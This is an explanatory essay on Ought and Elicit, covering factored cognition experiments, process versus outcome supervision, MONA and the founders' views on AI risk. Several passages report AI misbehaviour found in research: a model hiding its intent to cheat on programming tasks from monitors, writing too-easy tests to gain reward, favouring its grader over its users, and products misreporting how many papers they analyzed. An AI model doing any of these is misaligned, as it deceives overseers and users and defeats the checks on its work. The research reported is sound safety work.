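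Ought (2020) tested a similar idea quantitatively in an experiment whose researchers included Stuhlmüller and Byun. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim whether it was true or false, using subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to be right, with at least four judges for each step. A claim passed only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

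The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of true claims that passed | Share of passing claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotes | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Subclaims and quotes, in separate steps | 69% | 42% | 91% |

In the baseline condition, judges saw only the claim and performed at chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time.

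The gain over the baseline is real but fragile. Judges who saw the same evidence for the same step disagreed widely, and the researchers chose the passing rule after seeing the data, separately for each row. For the full arguments, the best rule came close to giving each judge a veto, since even the most skeptical estimates had to be above 23%. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers required a median estimate of 75%. The experiment showed that evidence helps a judge, but the researchers couldn't tell whether arguments split into several steps did better than a claim with quotes, which is the comparison that matters for factored cognition.

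The method itself seems to cause some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotes calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review showed that they were older (one is a college graduate), but the evidence was too scattered for a short rebuttal quote. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that the film was good, although no single sentence did.

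Ought proposed larger arguments as a remedy, and hoped that trees with five levels would be more reliable than trees with two. The weakest-step rule makes this difficult. The two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps, one for the main claim and about three for its subclaims. At the same branching rate, five-level arguments would have about 150 steps. Even if judges wrongly rejected a sound step only 1% of the time, independently of each other, a true claim would pass about 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰).

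By 2022, Stuhlmüller considered the early findings brittle. When an experiment failed, he said, it was hard to know whether factored cognition was at fault or the team had picked the wrong task.

Later tests used language models on real research questions. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a team that included Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote programs that chain model calls. An open-source tool recorded every call so people could find and fix the step that went wrong. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on Qasper, a set of questions about language-processing papers.

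The lower figures are for programs that split the task less. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is about a different comparison, with a model trained end to end on the same task. The fixes also included giving a step more context or having the model reason at greater length, so splitting can't explain all of the improvement. The gains are still much larger than in 2020, and they are on tasks that matter to researchers.

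In 2022 Stuhlmüller said that about 10% of Elicit's statements still misrepresented their sources, which he called "obviously still unacceptable", and listed splitting up verification as one remedy. *Factored Verification* (2023), by Charlie George and Stuhlmüller, applied this idea by having a model break a summary into separate claims and compare each with the source. The method detected made-up content with 76.2% accuracy on a standard test of summaries, where guessing gets about 50%. When models used its criticisms to correct their own summaries of papers, the average number of errors per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4 and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. But the same imperfect method counted those errors, so the true numbers could be different.

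### The race since 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun had written that impressive results from process-based feedback might shift research culture toward their approach. One such result came the following year, when OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on final answers to math problems with feedback on every step of the solution. Step-by-step feedback did significantly better, even when judged by final answers.

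People use the word "process" for both OpenAI's setup and factored cognition, but they are different methods. In OpenAI's setup, one model sees the entire problem and writes all the steps, and nothing guarantees that those steps produced the answer. In a factored system, each step gets only the information it needs for its own small question, and the next step gets only its output.

The big laboratories then moved toward training on outcomes anyway. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to teach their models to reason. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. For R1's math and programming problems, the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and concluded that the benefit didn't justify the extra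 computation. Training of this kind has since become standard for leading models. Stuhlmüller and Byun were right about the pressure toward end-to-end training, which has so far prevailed over the approach they favored. Their point about usefulness has held up better, since the early gains were largest in math and programming, where a computer can check the result.

Some researchers at OpenAI preferred outcome-based rewards for safety reasons. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which people can check for signs of trouble. Rewarding thoughts that look good pushes the model to hide bad ones. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model penalized for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks learned to conceal the intention and kept cheating.

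In 2022, Stuhlmüller compared his approach with this kind of monitoring. Both aim for written reasoning that is complete and actually leads to the conclusion. He wanted to ensure this by splitting the work into steps that don't share the larger context, and by not optimizing the reasoning end to end. The 2025 result gives his approach some support, because it shows how reasoning can go wrong when one model has the full context and also learns what its overseers like to read. It doesn't show that splitting the work would have prevented the cheating.

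Newer evidence also points to the danger that he and Byun described. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often, as one would expect if optimizing for a score teaches a model to please whoever assigns the score. However, the study didn't include a process-based system, and a model trained on step-by-step approval might also learn to please its grader.

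The closest recent relative of the 2022 proposal is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which a team at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action at step t according to all the rewards that follow:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA drops every later reward and adds an overseer's approval aₜ, so training adjusts the action using only rₜ + aₜ. The overseer may think hard about the future, consult forecasts or ask the model to explain itself, but must not wait to see what the action leads to.

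In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and received a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, it gained nothing from easy tests, because the later reward didn't affect how it learned to write them, and the overseer approved only of tests that looked useful.

Byrnes has since added a note to his critique saying that MONA is now another name for the idea he was discussing, so his objections about cost apply to it too. Like Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal, MONA rules out training a model on a step's eventual results. But it doesn't require the steps to be small or people to understand how the model arrived at them, and a model can still mislead its overseer within a single step.

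## Their views on products, research automation and AI risk

Ought could have continued its factored cognition experiments and published the results without building a product. In August 2022, during Ought's question session (AMA) on the EA Forum, someone asked why it didn't work directly on alignment instead of building a product. Several staff members replied, giving different reasons.

### Why build a product

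In the longest answer, Stuhlmüller wrote that he didn't think there was a single best approach and wanted different teams to try different ones. He said Ought's approach depended on reasoning steps that people endorse, which are hard to develop without users who care about good reasoning and have real problems to solve. A product also helped the team choose what to study. In the early experiments, choosing between movie reviews, SAT questions and forecasts had felt about as hard as designing the method.

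He also saw a risk that the team might learn nothing about alignment from building the features users want most, and that the best fix for a product problem might be a bigger model. Another risk was that the team might split up tasks even where this didn't help, because that was the method it had. He thought the combination had been good for Ought so far, but imagined they would "have a harder time making good choices here" as a for-profit.

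Thirteen months later, Elicit was a for-profit. The board's stated reason was that a company could raise money and grow. That explains why they took the risk but doesn't reduce it. In 2022 Stuhlmüller had told a commenter on Ought's theory of change that a nonprofit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Elicit's charter lets its directors weigh the mission against profit, but the company still has to sell a product.

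Byun's answers in the same session, under the username jungofthewon, were more commercial. She called willingness to pay one of the best signs of value, though she wanted to balance income against keeping the tool accessible. Ought was trying out donations from users and might launch spin-off products that made more money. More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, about 10,000 used it each month, and users said it saved them one or two hours a week. She thought Ought would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, such as a randomized trial.

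### Alignment windfalls

Brady gave a more strategic reason. He wrote that alignment researchers already knew many of the things to avoid but lacked a safer method of building AI that could compete with the usual one. He wanted Elicit to prove that such a method existed, so that others would copy it out of self-interest.

This became the main idea of *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*, which Elicit published on its blog in February 2024. The essay also appears on Stuhlmüller's EA Forum account. Byun is listed in the acknowledgments for commenting on a draft, so the essay isn't a joint statement by the two founders.

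The essay starts from the "alignment tax", a common term for the extra cost of making AI safe. Stuhlmüller uses it to mean an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI but to lose money over the next 3 to 12 months. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that the company expects to help with alignment and to make money in that time.

One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more like those rated highly. This accounted for an estimated 5–20% of the total cost of an early OpenAI model, but it paid for itself because models without it were hard to sell. Labenz, the podcast host, had tested a version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, and it once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress.

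The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which depends on what a company expects. Human feedback made GPT-4 fit to sell, but Stuhlmüller conceded in a footnote that the change might be more cosmetic than deep. Customers pay for safety they can see, so the incentive works for Elicit, whose users can click on a citation and catch a false claim. They can't check this way whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions, the failure that worried Stuhlmüller most in 2022. He saw windfalls as one layer of defense among several, including regulation.

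### From forecasts to general reasoning

Ought's first tools were for forecasting. In 2020 it released Ergo, a programming library that, according to Ought's *Introducing Ergo*, let people import questions and crowd forecasts from sites such as Metaculus and write their own models. When someone asked in 2022 why Ought had abandoned Ergo, Stuhlmüller answered that for many questions the bottleneck was the research and reasoning behind a forecast, and that better software for handling probabilities didn't help much with that.

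In their 2022 theory of change, Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore planned to move from literature review to other research tasks, such as judging which projects are worth pursuing, and then to a general assistant for "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions". They wanted to help experts get further than they could before, and to give people without the time or training access to good reasoning. Brady thought the method could also work for journalism, think tanks and policy.

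### Objections to better reasoning tools

A commenter on the theory of change asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Stuhlmüller expected the overall effect on existential risk to be good. He replied that the worry applies only if Elicit is very useful for capabilities research, in which case it should be very useful for safety research too.

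That argument is weaker than it looks, because if both kinds of research go twice as fast, governments and other institutions still have half as long to prepare. Stuhlmüller also planned to favor safety research by concentrating on safety researchers, but admitted that Ought wasn't doing this very well yet. Elicit has since concentrated on drug companies. This reduces the original worry, since drug development isn't AI research, but it also removes most of the promised benefit.

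The same commenter worried about helping companies, militaries and governments that are careless about side effects. Stuhlmüller wanted careless people to use Elicit, because he thought they would notice more unintended consequences with it. "In a sense, we're all less careful actors right now," he wrote. To guard against people with bad aims, he relied on choosing whom to work with and monitoring use. The commenter was still uneasy, because important actors rarely do enough even about risks that people understand fairly well, such as pandemics. This is a good reply, because a government can use a reasoning tool to see what it has overlooked and still not care. Stuhlmüller answered that his view was only a current guess and that Ought would change its plans if the downsides turned out to outweigh the benefits.

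In the question session, Cale asked whether people could use high-quality reasoning to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller thought misuse was more tractable than alignment because it resembles problems people already deal with. Cale then asked whether Stuhlmüller would reconsider the product if he couldn't monitor and restrict its use, but nobody answered in the thread.

Someone else raised confirmation bias, since a tool that finds evidence quickly can also find one-sided evidence quickly. Brady replied that some people end up with one-sided evidence by accident and others go looking for it. For the first group, Elicit showed papers that reached different conclusions and didn't rank papers higher for being cited often. He expected it to give the second group little advantage over other search tools in the long run. He also thought professional researchers were relatively immune to accidental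 confirmation bias. That seems too generous, because researchers have careers and theories to protect.

Byun explained her distrust of reputation more fully in the 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. She said that citation counts and journal rankings are rough approximations, and that one of the foundational papers on CRISPR gene editing appeared in a lower-tier journal. She wanted Elicit to judge a study's methods directly and let researchers set their own standards, because a sample of ten may be the best available for a rare disease but useless in oncology.

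### Wise enough, fast enough

In October 2025 Stuhlmüller gave a talk at The Curve, an AI conference, and turned it into an essay for Elicit, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* He begins by describing two tools he would like to have. The first would bring back the forecasting that Ought had set aside. A user could ask what would happen if California tried to secede from the US, and the software would make the question precise and lay out possible paths with a probability for each. The second would put a reliability note next to everyone on X (formerly Twitter), based on hundreds of their past claims. A note might describe someone as mostly truthful but prone to overhyping certain AI developments.

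These are part of a larger hope that AI will help people predict the future, agree on what is true, make better decisions, negotiate and oversee those in power. He stresses that this doesn't require superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that people can build many of the tools with current models.

Speed matters because Stuhlmüller expects AI at some point to reach human level and then speed up AI research, possibly leaving only 6 to 12 months until superintelligence. People could get far more done in those months than before, but AI would be doing so much thinking that they might be unable to keep up with it. He wants the ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than the ability to change or destroy it, so the tools should be well on their way into use before this period starts.

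For the "wise enough" part, Stuhlmüller separates raising the floor (improving everyone's reasoning) from raising the ceiling (doing better than any person can now). Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, is an example of raising the floor. Most posts don't get a note because people have to write them. X had recently accepted the first note written by AI, and he imagines AI notes on every social media post and news site.

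He would also like public tests of how honestly models reason. These could check whether ChatGPT is biased toward its maker, OpenAI, whether a model flatters its users, or whether things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Once such results are widely known, AI companies have a reason to improve them. This may be the most practical proposal in the essay, because it needs no new technology and a small team could run the tests.

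An AI mediator could talk to every member of a group separately and look for a decision they can all accept. Software could also assess each of the social, economic and technological forces acting on a country such as Kenya in more depth than a think tank has time for. Stuhlmüller ultimately hopes for a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games like chess and Go, that would search a huge tree of possible events and responses. But AlphaZero became superhuman by playing millions of games whose rules determined the winner, and a planner has no comparable set of results for Kenya. A scenario tool could still be more thorough than people, but there is much less reason to expect it to become superhuman in the same way.

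Stuhlmüller doesn't know whether AI will make people wise enough in time. He thinks getting people to use the tools may matter more than building them, and he invites readers to tell him if the whole idea is wrong.

### Two essays from 2026

Two more posts on the company blog are about what AI models can and can't do. *What's going on in AI?* (2026) is an excerpt from Elicit's April investor update, and *Planning is unsolved* followed on May 4. Both are written in the first person singular by someone who evidently helps run the company, probably Stuhlmüller, who defended the main arguments of both in the 2026 interview. But Labenz credited the posts to his guests without saying which of them wrote them, so they are best read as company statements.

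The investor update gives 2030 as the median forecast for when leading AI companies would rather fire all their human researchers than all their AIs. Elicit took this date from forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, and noted that the milestone could easily come sooner. It also named Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress, and Eli Lifland, who expected slower progress, though they were predicting slightly different milestones. Elicit expected much automation before 2030, which leaves only a few years for the adoption Stuhlmüller called for in 2025.

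Elicit warned its investors about extreme inequality, AI-supported authoritarianism, new bioweapons and existential risk from misaligned AI, and wrote that the world didn't seem on track to deal with them in time. It saw two options besides getting lucky. Countries and companies could agree to slow down while they build institutions and write regulations, or they could keep going and use early AI to do that work faster. Elicit's business pursues the second option, but the company didn't reject the first.

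In the update, Elicit argued that AI has progressed fastest on tasks that are easy to verify and don't require new ideas. For example, a program's test results provide a clear signal for training. Elicit didn't expect this imbalance to change quickly.

Elicit found support in the system card, or report, that Anthropic published on its model Claude Mythos. Elicit read it as showing that Mythos made things up much less often than earlier models but was still weak at judging how confident to be, telling correlation from causation, and working out which strategies would succeed where it couldn't easily check. Stuhlmüller drew a similar contrast in the interview, saying that mathematicians can write formal proofs that others can check, but fuzzier fields have hardly developed anything comparable.

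Elicit's answer is to make hard-to-verify tasks easier to check, for example by splitting them up, tracing claims to their sources and looking for contradictions between answers. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that he had informally tested several AI products by asking them to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had actually analyzed, models replied that they hadn't done all 100. Elicit's agent instead writes a short program that applies the same steps to every paper. Byun said that no other model could guarantee this for 10,000 documents, but Stuhlmüller had just mentioned that Anthropic seemed to have launched a feature with similar properties.

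He is also working on what he calls world models, explicit records of what an AI has concluded from a body of evidence. One search on a particular cancer left him with about 5,000 relevant papers, too many for a model to reason about coherently at once. He wants a representation that people can inspect and that gives consistent answers about what will happen, what a treatment would change and what would have happened otherwise. He pointed out that researchers have long studied such questions with graphical models, which are closely related to the probabilistic programs he used to work on. He described this as ongoing research.

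The same update shows how being a for-profit limited Elicit's choice of problems. Elicit wrote that it couldn't start with problems that lack good revenue potential, and it chose health economics, which estimates how cost-effective drugs are. The work is valuable and hard to check, and it spans several fields. Elicit admitted that it is also "significantly about persuasion", because drug companies have to convince authorities that their products are worth paying for. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun had said they didn't want AI to become better at persuasion, among other things, than at planning and decision-making. Elicit hopes to offset this by helping regulators too. Choosing health economics is the kind of compromise Stuhlmüller had in mind when he said that for-profits make worse choices, though it doesn't prove that he was right.

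*Planning is unsolved* is about drug trials, product launches and Elicit's own strategy. Models must learn to plan to finish long tasks, but that doesn't make them equally good at helping people plan. A model can work out how to make a program pass its tests and still give shallow advice on which drugs to develop. Elicit wants tools that simulate many ways a trial could go and look for weaknesses in the plan, and others that check whether the planner considered all the evidence.

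The support for this is mostly personal experience. Stuhlmüller said in the interview that models were "surprisingly useless" for company strategy, and that they change their probabilities too readily when someone raises a consideration they should already have taken into account. He has two AI systems for planning his week, one that talks it through with him and a fully automatic one that he hates. Elicit has since built its own test, *BioDecisionBench*, which has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences, and reports that its new research agent did best. Because Elicit designed the test, this result doesn't show much about how its rivals compare, but the tasks are closer to real decisions than programming problems are.

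Labenz wondered whether planning still matters now that software is cheap to write, since a company could build everything and see what works. Byun answered that users' attention is still limited, and that a company can spend years improving a feature that works without finding out that something else would have been better. Stuhlmüller gave the example of patients, who can usually join only one or at most two clinical trials.

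Byun predicts that AI will do the first draft of nearly all work within a few years, leaving people to judge whether the work was the right thing to do and whether they can trust it. She thinks this judging will take a lot of effort, because people often can't explain what good work looks like, even to themselves. She sees the change more as a shift in the skills people need than as a loss of jobs. But she didn't say how many people would be employed to do the judging, which determines whether jobs disappear. Stuhlmüller was less sure where things were heading. He said models trained to look good could make public reasoning worse, while models trained to seek the truth could help people see what to fix next.

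### How well Elicit finds papers

Elicit's claim to improve research depends first on whether it finds the right papers, and test results vary widely. Independent researchers have compared it with the full searches that specialists run for systematic reviews. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses Using Four Case Studies*, found that Elicit retrieved an average of 39.5% of the included studies, against 94.5% for the original searches. However, a larger share of its results was relevant (41.8% against 7.6%), and it found some studies that the original searches had missed. Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, reported that Elicit found only 3 of the 20 articles in an existing review, plus 3 new ones. In May 2026 Elicit reported 95% search recall across 994 reviews by Cochrane,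 an organization known for rigorous medical reviews. The product has changed since the independent studies, so both sets of figures could be right, but the 95% figure comes from the company that sells the tool. For now, the evidence supports using Elicit to supplement a full search, not to replace it. The randomized trial Byun suggested in 2022 could help show whether Elicit leads researchers to better conclusions.
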